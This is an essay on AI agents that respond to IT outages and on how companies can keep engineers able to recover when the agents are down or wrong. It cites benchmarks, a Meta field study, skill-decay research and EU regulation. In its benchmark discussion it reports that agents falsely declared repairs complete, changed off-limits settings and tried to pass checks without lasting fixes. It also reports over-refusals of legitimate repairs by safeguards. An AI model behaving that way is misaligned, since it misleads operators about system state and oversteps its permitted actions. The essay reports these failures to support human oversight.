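Agents did worse on unfamiliar failures. SREGym includes 13 problems of kinds missing from earlier benchmarks, such as hardware faults and self-sustaining overloads like the auto-scaler's. Claude Code's success rate was 61% on problems taken from earlier benchmarks and 28% on these 13. The size of the drop is uncertain, because its success rate on the same 13 rose to 49% when Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances, which should have made the problems harder. The other two agents with strong models stayed below 20% with or without the disturbances. In one problem, a failing disk occasionally returned errors. Every agent blamed the application's code, and none proposed checking the disk.

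In Incident-Arena, finding the repair was often easier than completing the recovery. Agents typically took their first correct action within about three minutes, and in 55% of runs they took every action in the reference solution. Yet 41% of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared the job finished while the service was still recovering, for example while a backlog of work remained. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule, often by continuing to adjust something it had already fixed. When a task had several faults and the agent repaired only some of them, it declared the job complete 92% of the time. Letting the models reason for longer barely helped.

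None of these three benchmarks had people attempt the same tasks. Fu and colleagues cite another, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators repaired 93% of the problems safely and the best automated system repaired 18%. But DBA-Bench covers only databases, and the people it tested were in practice. Engineers who had left databases to an agent for five years might do far worse.

The best evidence from real incidents comes from *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that has investigated several thousand incidents in the systems that choose and rank what Meta's users see. The agent found the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Half the time, it had a first useful hypothesis within seven minutes. When responders had its help, the time from detecting an incident to containing it was about 52% shorter. Nobody assigned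 incidents to the agent at random, so it may have received ones that suited it, but it would be surprising if that explained all of such a large difference.

People still carry out the containment and repairs at Meta, and they also supply much of the information Diviner uses. The engineers who own each service write the diagnostic checks for it, review Diviner's investigations and approve changes to Diviner's stored knowledge. They can do this because they know how their services fail. If Meta let that knowledge lapse because Diviner was working well, Diviner would probably get worse too, much as the factory's inspection model did when no practiced inspectors were left to correct it.

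Agents probably already match or beat people on many routine incidents, especially on speed, but not yet on novel ones. They are improving quickly, which raises the question of whether a much better agent would make people's competence unnecessary.

### How often the agent can be away

Suppose engineers working alone fail to restore service in time in 5 of every 100 incidents. The company then brings in an agent that resolves 95 of every 100 and passes the 5 hardest to the engineers, who fail on 2. The engineers get out of practice, so if the agent is unavailable and they have to handle all 100, they fail on 20, four times as many as before.

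If a share u of incidents strikes while the agent is unavailable, the expected number of failures per 100 incidents is

2(1 − u) + 20u = 2 + 18u

This is below 5 as long as u is below one-sixth. An agent that is down 1% of the time, at moments unrelated to the incidents, would result in 2.18 failures, less than half the original number. On these figures the company should delegate, even though its engineers have become much worse at recovery.

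The limit moves a lot when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Delegation is better if the share of incidents that strike while the agent is unavailable is below |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The agent prevents half of all incidents | 44% |
| Engineers lose more practice and fail on 40 of 100 without the agent | 8% |
| The agent's own changes raise the number of incidents from 100 to 150 | 7% |
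| The agent's own changes raise it to 200 | 3% |
| Failures cost ten times as much in incidents that strike while the agent is unavailable | 2% |
| Failing on a hard incident costs five times as much as failing on an easy one | Never better |

The last row depends on which incidents the engineers used to fail on. Suppose that in every 100 incidents, they used to fail on 4 easy ones and 1 hard one, and that with the agent there are only 2 failures, both on hard incidents. If an easy failure costs $10,000 and a hard one costs $50,000, the company's losses per 100 incidents rise from $90,000 to $100,000, even if the agent is always available.

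The example also assumes that the agent recognizes the incidents it can't resolve and hands them over. If it left three of the other 95 unrepaired but reported them as fixed, the total would return to 5 even with perfect availability. The premature announcements in Incident-Arena make this a realistic worry.

### When the agent and the system fail together

An agent that is down 1% of the time can be unavailable for far more than 1% of incidents if its outages and the incidents have the same cause. It would reach the one-sixth limit if incidents were about 20 times as frequent while it was down as at other times. This could happen if the ticket company's website and its agent ran in the same data center, or if the agent had to sign in through the login service it was supposed to repair.

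The benchmarks provide little evidence on this because their agents had working access. Fu and colleagues blocked most of the internet but kept the connection to the AI companies' models open. Even so, the models sometimes refused to work on a repair because anti-hacking safeguards misclassified it as an attack. Trying again usually solved this, but during an outage a refusal leaves an engineer without the agent's help, just as if the agent were down.

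Partial access can be worse than none. Ghosh and colleagues warn that agents may take a failed query as evidence that nothing is wrong. For example, an agent might ask for the past hour's login errors, get nothing back because the log store is down, and conclude that login is working. Diviner therefore treats a failed query differently from one that succeeded and found nothing.

A second agent from another vendor helps when one vendor has an outage. If each agent is unavailable for 5% of incidents and their outages are unrelated, both are unavailable for 0.25%. But the second agent needs its permissions and passwords in advance, and neither agent can help if the company's own network has failed.

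Two agents that are both available can still make the same mistake. Clark and colleagues tested agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, and found that they all tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause but set it aside because it was unrelated to the anomaly the agent was pursuing. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes the same habit in another agent, which often left some of the available files unread. If two agents each misdiagnose 30% of incidents, they will both be wrong on 9% of incidents if their errors are independent, but on 30% if they misdiagnose the same ones. A team that treats their agreement as confirmation could be badly misled.

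Some evidence suggests that models fail differently. In Incident-Arena, the two GPT-6 models often ran out of time, while Claude Opus 5 and several others more often changed off-limits settings. A second agent might therefore finish a repair that the first did not. But two agents can also fail on the same incident in different ways, so a company would want to know how often a second agent succeeds where the first has failed before relying on it.

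### What an agent's memory holds

Many agents currently don't retain what they learn about a company's systems, so they might not make up for what its engineers forget. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) reports that today's incident agents discard what they learned at the end of each investigation and start the next one without it. Human teams keep such lessons in written reviews and playbooks. The paper cites a Google figure that a good playbook cuts average repair time to about a third.

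D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, gave an agent a memory that people could also read. Eight engineers at Amazon Web Services used it on 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks. The agent searched the runbooks and posted a first assessment, typically within 36 seconds. In the study's second phase, it also compared that assessment with how the engineers had resolved the incident, then proposed runbook edits to cover what it had missed. The engineers decided whether to adopt the edits.

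The runbooks grew, but the effect on speed was unclear. The average time to resolve an automatic alarm rose from about three days in the first week to 13 days in the third, then fell to less than one day by the eighth. In the second phase, it varied between one and nine days. The study had no comparison group, and the agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is much weaker than current models.

Engineers can still read the runbooks when the agent is down, but the agent learned by comparing its assessments with what people did. If it handled every ticket itself, it could learn only from its own work, and an incident it wrongly marked as resolved could enter the runbook as a success.

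Memory also misses things that never come up in work with an AI. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes a system in which one employee's agent can ask a colleague's agent for relevant memories. This might have led Rosa to Hal's knowledge of the search store even if she didn't know he had it. But Sundaresan says that such memories hold only "residues" of tacit knowledge, the parts that surface while someone works with an AI. They don't include physical skills or knowledge that a group holds collectively. The argument is theoretical, and Sundaresan has built a prototype but hasn't measured whether it helps.

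The ticket company illustrates this limitation. If Ines learns in a phone call that the bank is about to change how it handles refunds, no agent will know about it unless she tells one. If an experienced engineer glances at an alarm and rightly ignores it, there may be no record of the decision or the reason for it.

An agent doesn't need to copy everything people know. It may learn to recognize a failing database from thousands of old graphs without acquiring an engineer's intuition about them. This approach could work well for patterns in recorded data, but it can't supply facts that nobody recorded.

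Stored memories can also go out of date. If another agent moves the login records again in January, a memory from December will send the next responder to the wrong place, as Marek's did. Diviner deals with this by treating past incidents as sources of hypotheses to check against current evidence. It also gives each piece of stored knowledge a human owner, who therefore has to keep up with the service.

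### When the agent is present but wrong

The worked example treats the agent as either working or absent. An agent can also be available but wrong, as Replit's was when it said a rollback was impossible. People then have to decide whether to believe it.

Engineers who check an agent's diagnosis may have little evidence to work from. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models diagnose faults and whether they gather the evidence to confirm their answers. In about three cases in ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering that evidence. An engineer who wants to check such an answer has to repeat much of the investigation. Fu and colleagues also found that all the models they tested sometimes tried to pass the checks without properly repairing the system, for instance by deliberately restoring it temporarily instead of making a lasting fix. They used AI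 judges to identify these attempts, and the judges sometimes disagreed, so it is hard to say how common the attempts were.

The experiment with nurses that Reed cited tested how people respond to wrong advice. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 as *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated their concern about ten patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Good performance meant more concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and less for the others.

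All participants saw the patients' vital signs and test results. In some cases they had no AI help, and in others they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes highlighting relevant data, or both. Reed reported that participants did 53–67% better with the most correct predictions and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones. According to the researchers' own account in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), these percentages are relative to how well participants could tell emergencies from other cases on their own. A drop of about 100% therefore means that a misleading prediction shifted their ratings by roughly as much as their unaided ratings differed between the two kinds of patient.

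Participants followed the AI's wrong predictions even in some cases that they handled easily without it. Showing them notes that didn't support the prediction made little difference. AI Frontiers adds that participants didn't reliably recognize when the AI was wrong, and that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

An engineer who could diagnose a fault alone may fail to do so after reading an agent's confident but mistaken explanation. This counts against relying on agents even when a person checks their work, and it also complicates the case for keeping people in practice.

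Engineers may be better protected than these participants, most of whom were students making a single judgment about each patient from a screen. An engineer can often test a diagnosis by restarting a server or reversing a change and seeing whether the service recovers. But the test must be able to show that the diagnosis is wrong, and choosing such a test requires an understanding of the system that doesn't come from the agent. During the login outage, for example, adding space to the database would have changed nothing, and a responder who knew how login worked would have taken that as a reason to look elsewhere.

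## Ways to keep people able to recover

Engineers who can test an agent's diagnosis have usually learned how by diagnosing faults themselves. A company that hands this work to agents therefore has to arrange for its engineers to practice. It can also spread knowledge among its staff and build systems that take less knowledge to restore. Researchers have tested few of these measures on teams that use AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from pilots, doctors and laboratory volunteers.

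### Taking the work back for short periods

The simplest measure is to switch the agent off for a while and let people do its work. Great Circle suggests manual deployments at quiet times, when a mistake does little harm. An engineer might release one update a week by hand and watch the system for half an hour afterward. Manual work mainly restores awareness, because the engineer has to look at what the system is doing now, but it should also slow skill decay if done often enough.

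Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly handing a task back to people helps them notice when automation fails. Volunteers spent three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulator, where they steered, managed fuel and watched for failures in the automation that monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes they were poor at noticing these failures. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then gave it back. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. Both groups caught significantly more failures in the remaining 40 minutes or so.

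Ten minutes out of ninety is not much time to give up. But an improvement within the same experiment probably reflects attention more than skill, and it doesn't show whether an engineer who takes over for an hour one month will perform any better the next. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites this experiment and six other studies for several benefits, including maintaining skills, but does not specify which study found which benefit. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between work with and without AI, but did not test the idea.

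An operations team could have the on-call engineer do the agent's monitoring for the first half hour of each shift. This would give the engineer roughly the same warm-up that the plant operators Bainbridge described got by arriving early.

### What airlines require, and how fast skills fade

Airlines have the most developed system of compulsory practice. Three US rules set most of the schedule below: eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, LegalFix's *§ 121.441* and eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots*. (The eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations.)

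| What the pilot must do | How often |
|---|---|
| Three takeoffs and landings | Every 90 days |
| A proficiency check or a simulator course (captains) | Every 6 months |
| Fly by hand at low speed, with unreliable speed readings, and on instrument departures and arrivals; recover from stalls and other upsets | Every 24 months |
| Recover from a bounced landing | Every 36 months |

Pilots who miss the 90-day requirement must make three more takeoffs and landings under supervision, including one with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. Training takes extra time, though in some cases only a little. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the US rule on stalls and upsets added two hours to initial classroom training and 30 minutes to recurrent training, plus simulator time.

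Regulators thought these intervals necessary, but they don't guarantee that a crew will recover from a failure. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, describes TransAsia Airways Flight 235, whose crew misdiagnosed the problem after one propeller stopped producing thrust. The aircraft could have kept flying on the other engine, but it crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. A software company that copies the airlines should spend more practice time on diagnosis than on typing repair commands, since Casner's 747 pilots had kept their hand-flying skills better than their ability to recognize faults.

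Medical research gives a rough idea of how often people need to practice. The review *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in managing emergency airways and using defibrillators declines between four and six months after training. Skill in keyhole surgery lasts six to eight months, and skill in one kind of catheter insertion lasts over a year. In *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills*, emergency doctors' performance of rare pediatric procedures was 15% worse six months after simulator training. It then held steady for a long time, but by four years it was no better than that of doctors who never had the training.

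Other studies found less skill loss. The beginners in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* kept about 76% of their gain in speed and about 68% of their reduction in errors, although the second figure could plausibly be from 25% to 92%. *Surgery and technical skill decay* concludes that no single interval fits all surgical skills. Most of this research is on trainees. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found little data on senior doctors and a heavy reliance on simulations scored with checklists.

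A drill on each critical service every three months is a reasonable starting point. That matches the airlines' interval for ordinary flying and comes before most of the declines in medical skills. For the ticket company's six services, it means two drills a month. Spreading them out should work better than holding them all in one week. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a small to medium benefit from spacing practice in mathematics. Spacing alone is unlikely to make up for too little practice.

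### Drills, simulators and failures caused on purpose

A recovery drill is a planned exercise in which people handle a simulated or deliberately caused failure. The easiest kind to run is a discussion. Great Circle proposes telling a team that its AI tools are down and asking how it would investigate a problem in the live service. An hour-long discussion can reveal that nobody knows where the logs are, but it doesn't require anyone to find anything in them.

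A simulator also lets engineers practice investigating an outage. In one offered by Uptime Labs and Rootly, an incident software company where Kalache works, an engineer leads the response to an outage at an invented online store. The engineer uses monitoring tools and deals with a chief executive and a support team played by AI models. Neither Kalache nor Great Circle gives measurements of how much such training helps. Practice in forming hypotheses and coordinating people should slow the decay of those skills, but engineers will learn nothing about their own systems, such as their login service, because the simulated store is a different system.

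Engineers can learn about their own system by causing a failure in it on purpose, a practice known as chaos engineering. Suppose the ticket company's engineers had filled up the search store one quiet morning in October, with extra space ready to add. Customers would have started losing their sessions, and the team would have learned, two months before the real outage, that login depended on the search store. Deliberate failures are therefore particularly good for building integrative knowledge. They briefly disrupt service for some customers, and the engineers need a way to end the experiment immediately. Experimenting on a copy of the system is safer, but the copy may lack the traffic that makes the real one fail.

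US rules let simulator sessions count in full toward a pilot's required takeoffs and landings, so in principle drills can replace real work completely. But an airline simulator closely imitates one type of aircraft, which changes little from year to year. A company would have to update an equally faithful copy of its software after every change its agents made. The rules also forbid pilots to skip to another point in the flight when they use a simulator to make up missed landings. Software drills often skip ahead in a similar way by announcing that an incident has begun, so participants don't practice detecting it. It would be better to let the drill's first alarm arrive among the day's ordinary ones.

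The advantage of drills over real incidents is that the company can choose the failure. A month of routine incidents, such as full disks, may include nothing unfamiliar, but a drill can reproduce a failure that happens once in five years. A drill on an unfamiliar fault may therefore teach more than a routine incident. It probably teaches less than a novel incident, because the participants know that somebody planted the fault and that it has a solution.

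### How many incidents people should keep

A company can also reserve some real incidents for people. This keeps up the team's stock of experience, and the learning curve from the shipyard and aircraft studies gives a rough idea of how many it takes. On an 80% curve, every halving of experience makes a task take 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as long. So if people keep half of their experience, recovery takes 25% longer in the long run. For any other limit, the share of experience to keep is

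share = m^(−1/b), with b = 0.32

where m is the acceptable recovery time as a multiple of the old one. If the company will accept a 50% rise, m is 1.5 and the share is 28%.

The earlier example had 20 incidents a month, 18 routine and 2 novel. People handle the novel ones in any case, so the table shows how many routine incidents they must also handle themselves. That number depends on how much they learn from a routine incident about handling novel ones.

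| Acceptable rise in recovery time | Experience to keep | Routine incidents kept, if each teaches as much as a novel one | If it teaches 70% as much | If it teaches 10% as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 13 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| 25% | 50% | 8 of 18 | 8 of 18 | None |
| 50% | 28% | 4 of 18 | 3 of 18 | None |
| 100% | 12% | Fewer than 1 | None | None |

The first few incidents that people handle reduce task time the most. If people handle only the 2 novel incidents, a task that once took an hour takes 126 minutes. If they handle 4 incidents in all, it takes 101 minutes. Increasing the number from 10 to 12 saves only about 4 minutes.

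How much experience people need to keep depends heavily on the steepness of the curve, which nobody has measured for operations teams. With the steeper curve that Benkard estimated for Lockheed, recovery time would rise by 54–67% if people kept half the experience, and they would have to keep 70–74% to hold the rise to 25%. With the nearly flat curve of the Mississippi paramedics, recovery time would rise by only 2–3% if people kept half. A company should also set its target as a number of incidents rather than a percentage.

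Reserving some routine incidents for people increases the downtime from those incidents. Suppose an agent fixes a routine incident in six minutes, while a practiced person takes an hour, or 75 minutes after losing half their experience. Giving people eight routine incidents a month then adds about nine hours of disruption, but the practice helps them resolve the month's two novel incidents sooner. If people learn as much from routine incidents as from novel ones, total downtime falls when a practiced team would need more than about five and a half hours to resolve a novel incident. The threshold rises to about seven hours if they learn 70% as much, and to about 32 hours if they learn 10% as much. In that last case, most companies would do better to let the agent handle all the routine incidents and use the time for drills.

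The company can reduce delays for customers by choosing which incidents to reserve for engineers. An internal report that runs slowly is a better exercise than a failed payment page. The agent can also stand by and take over if the engineer has not made progress after 15 minutes. Engineers would then practice diagnosis on many incidents without making customers wait for them to finish.

Drills can replace some of the practice people lose when agents handle incidents. If the target is ten incidents a month, people handle four, and they learn half as much from a drill as from a real incident, the team needs twelve drills a month. A company that relies only on occasional drills, such as two a month, should therefore expect some decline.

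### Spreading knowledge across the team

Practice helps only if somebody who has practiced is available, so the first safeguard is to have at least two people who can restore each critical service. If each is reachable 80% of the time and their absences are independent, the service is uncovered 4% of the time, compared with 20% for one person. A second person also limits the damage when someone leaves the organization. But two people who split the same few incidents each get half the practice. Working on reserved incidents together gives both of them the experience, though it doubles the staff time.

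Rotating engineers between services addresses the loss of integrative knowledge by letting more of them see how the parts fit together. It also gives people like Wen, who joined after the agent, a reason to learn unfamiliar services. The evidence is indirect, but the patent study suggests that breadth may help a little. Engineers work more slowly for some weeks after each move, and if they move too often, nobody gets to know any service well. The team also has to announce each change so colleagues know whom to ask.

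A team can correct a stale directory by keeping a written map of who knows what and testing it. The map names two people for each service and gives the date each last restored it without the agent. Once a quarter, a colleague asks both people where the service keeps its data, what depends on it and how to undo its latest change, then checks their answers against the system. Fifteen minutes of this would have revealed that Marek's knowledge of login was out of date, while an untested map would still have listed him. The experiment on groups that lost a member suggests that even a short check like this can help.

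People should also write at least the first draft of any review of a novel incident. The agent can supply a timeline, but before reading its explanation, the responders should record what they believed at each point, what misled them and whom they had trouble finding. This protects the learning step of recovery. It takes perhaps a day of an engineer's time for each incident, and the support for it is mostly arguments like Jarvenpaa's about discussion and disagreement, rather than measurements of later recovery.

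The company needs a record of why agents make each change. Each entry should give the request, any alternatives the agent considered, what now depends on the change and how to reverse it. Engineers need to be able to read the record when the agent is down. An agent can write thousands of entries with little effort, but people have limited time to read them. A sensible compromise is to have a person review only entries that record a change in how two services depend on each other, such as the April decision to put login records in the search store. Responders should still check the recorded reason before relying on it.

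### How juniors can still meet real failures

Newcomers who never learned a skill need different treatment from people whose skills have decayed, because they have nothing to refresh. Kalache, who also co-founded a software engineering school, says that Dropbox complained that the graduates it hired from the school were weak at troubleshooting, so the school had students diagnose and repair broken infrastructure. Kalache argues that people can learn something by asking an agent to explain its repairs, but that this is no substitute for making the repairs themselves. This view fits Beane's findings about surgical trainees.

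The ticket company could give Wen the first attempt at three of its eight reserved incidents each month, with Ines or Hal alongside. Wen would then work on 36 real failures a year, on top of the drills. The senior engineer would step in when an action was risky, and no one would open the agent until Wen had written down a first guess at the cause.

The last condition has some experimental support. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant and later without it. They asked for more help when it was easier to get, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, which would explain some of the difference. The paper suggests interfaces that delay help, give partial hints or require a first attempt. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which practicing math with GPT-4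 harmed high school students' later work without it, while a tutor version that guided them step by step did less harm.

AI can actively help people learn, which is better than merely holding back. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested driving assistance that estimates what a learner is ready to learn. Sixty people practiced parallel parking or racing in a simulator. In the best result, their unassisted skill improved seven times as much as with ordinary shared control. They also had 50% fewer collisions than people who practiced alone. Steering a car gives much quicker feedback than diagnosing a database, but a training agent could plausibly set Wen a problem slightly harder than the last one and step in only before serious damage.

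Juniors who work this way will take longer to resolve incidents, and a senior engineer will lose time watching them. The company should count these hours as training, because if it sees them only as slow incident handling, it will be tempted to end the practice.

### Systems that people can restore without the agent

The measures above help people retain knowledge. A company can also design its systems so that recovery takes less knowledge, which helps no matter which kind of loss has occurred.

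The first step is to make an agent's actions reversible. Instead of deleting a database, the agent can disable it and leave it in place for 30 days. Before it changes stored data, it can save a copy. A feature like Replit's rollback then lets people restore data with little technical knowledge. Keeping this data takes up storage, and privacy rules may limit how long a company can keep deleted data. Some actions, such as sending an email to every customer, cannot be undone.

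A company can give an AI agent permissions in stages. A new agent might start with permission only to read, then to propose changes, then to make reversible ones by itself. A person would still approve anything irreversible, as Amazon reportedly requires its senior engineers to do for some AI-assisted changes. This limits how much people may have to repair and lets them see the most consequential changes. It also slows the agent, and people will stop reading approval requests if they arrive by the hundred, so the company should require approval only for the few actions it could not undo.

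Rollback has to work without the agent. An engineer should be able to start it with a short command or a button, using a password kept outside the company's normal login system. The instructions and older versions should be stored where they stay available if the main data center fails. Many teams could set this up in a few days, and would then need to test it after major changes. Even so, rollback may not quickly remove a defect as old as Microsoft's. Keeping agents' changes small and separate makes it more likely that people can reverse one without reversing the rest.

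Someone on every shift needs the authority to switch the agent off, so that an engineer who suspects at 3 a.m. that it is doing damage does not have to find a manager first.

### Timed tests with the agent off

A company could have all of these measures on paper and still have people who are unable to recover from a failure. It can test this directly by switching the agent off, introducing a fault and timing the response. The test should also block the company's backup agents. *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of about two to three hours in early September 2026, so a company with contracts at all three could have been left without an agent.

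Before the test, the company decides the longest each service may be down. For the ticket company, that might be 30 minutes for payments and a day for search. The main measure is whether the team restores service in time, but a team can meet the deadline by luck, so how it restored service matters too.

| What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Time from the fault to the first person noticing it | Customers would have noticed first |
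| Time to a correct diagnosis | The service is back, but nobody can explain why it failed |
| Number of people contacted before finding one who knows the service | The people on the map cannot help |
| Time to restore service | Longer than the limit set beforehand |
| Whether rollback and emergency passwords work | Anyone needs the agent or its supplier to use them |
| Whether a second person can repeat the recovery | Only one person can do it |

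Some tests should leave the agent running but simulate an error by it. The organizer gives responders a confident but false diagnosis in the agent's usual format and records how long they take to reject it. This covers the situation in the nursing experiment. In another version, responders are not allowed to trust anything the agent has touched.

Passing a few tests is only weak evidence that a team can recover without its agent. If a team passes ten out of ten, its true failure rate on similar faults could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After thirty passes out of thirty, the upper limit is about 10%. A company should therefore be cautious about announcing that it has this ability after a single afternoon of successful tests.

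Tests reveal a decline better than real incidents do, because the company can reuse the same kind of fault. If two-thirds of responders to a standard fault take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median time, about nine tests before the company adopts the agent and nine after would be enough to detect a doubling in recovery time. With real incidents, it would take 33 before and 33 after. People remember a fault they have seen, so each test needs a different responder or a variation on the fault. The company also needs to start testing before its engineers have lost practice, or it will have nothing to compare the later results with.

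### What the rules require in late 2026

The closest legal requirement is in the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Article 28 requires documented plans for leaving an outside technology supplier without disrupting the business, and these plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically" (text published by Springlex). The rule would normally cover an AI agent bought as an online service and used for an important function.

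Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), a vendor's summary, adds that contracts must give the customer an adequate transition period while the supplier keeps delivering, and that tests of the exit plan must consider unforeseen and persistent interruptions. The testing requirement matters more here, because an agent that fails without warning gives no transition period. DORA also requires board members to keep up enough knowledge and skill to assess technology risks, including through regular training, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*.

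Article 28 lets a company plan to move the work either to another supplier or back in-house. A bank could therefore comply with a tested plan to replace one AI agent with another, but its engineers might still be unable to diagnose a failure while neither agent was working.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 14, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, requires that the systems allow those people to understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much.

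None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030.

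Most operations agents will probably never be covered. The 2026 regulation narrows what counts as a safety component, and its explanatory text excludes systems intended only for purposes such as automation or service efficiency. The ticket company's agent would almost certainly be excluded. If the company operates in the EU, it does have a duty concerning AI literacy, meaning staff's general understanding of AI. The regulation weakened this duty too, so that companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure it.

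Even for high-risk systems, a competent overseer may know exactly when to stop an agent but have no idea how to run the service afterward. One part of Article 26 comes closer to requiring that ability. A company that has reason to think its system presents a risk must suspend it without undue delay, which it can do comfortably only if people can carry on without the system. The same article requires companies to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would have been too short for the ticket company's login change.

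Regulators may also have trouble telling whether overseers are competent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle human oversight requirements. An inspector could at least watch overseers perform a timed recovery. US airline rules already work roughly this way, requiring captains to demonstrate proficiency rather than just submit a plan for it.

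### Ritual, errors and cheaper competitors

Drills can become a ritual in which people learn the usual scenario, organizers choose faults that make the team look good, and managers file the result. Human oversight already has this problem. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert named Walter says too many people see it "as a panacea" that lets them stop worrying about the AI. A company can reduce the risk of drills becoming ritual by having someone outside the team choose the fault and by not punishing people for failing. If a team passes every drill for two years, the drills are probably too easy. DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyze the occasions when people override an AI system, which would also provide a check from ordinary work.

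Having people handle incidents can also introduce errors. If people make a harmful mistake in 2% of routine incidents and the agent in 1%, giving people eight incidents a month adds about one harmful mistake a year. That may be acceptable if the incidents involve a slow report, but not if they involve a hospital's medication system. Airlines avoid this risk by practicing engine failures in simulators, and software teams can practice dangerous repairs on a copy of the system. The learners in *Proximal State Nudging* had fewer collisions with assistance than without it, so an agent that blocks only destructive commands might remove much of the danger while leaving the diagnosis to the engineer. As agents improve, though, the gap in error rates will probably grow, and giving people real incidents will then add more harmful mistakes.

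The hardest objection to answer is that competitors who skip these measures have lower costs. For the ticket company, a month's program might consist of eight reserved incidents with two engineers on each (20 hours), two two-hour drills for all six engineers (24 hours), two written reviews (16 hours) and checks of the map (3 hours). The total is 63 hours, or about 7% of the engineers' time. If engineers account for 30% of the company's costs, the program adds about 2% to those costs. A rival without the program could charge 2% less, and customers would notice the lower price without seeing that the rival was less able to recover from failures.

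In finance and aviation, rules prevent some of this undercutting by imposing similar costs on every company. Elsewhere, large customers could ask for the results of agent-off tests before signing a contract, as they already do with security audits. Without rules or pressure from customers, the program has to pay for itself through shorter outages, and for some companies it won't. A business that can close for a day without much harm might reasonably adopt only the cheapest measures: a rollback that works without the agent, two people who know how to use it, and a test every few months.
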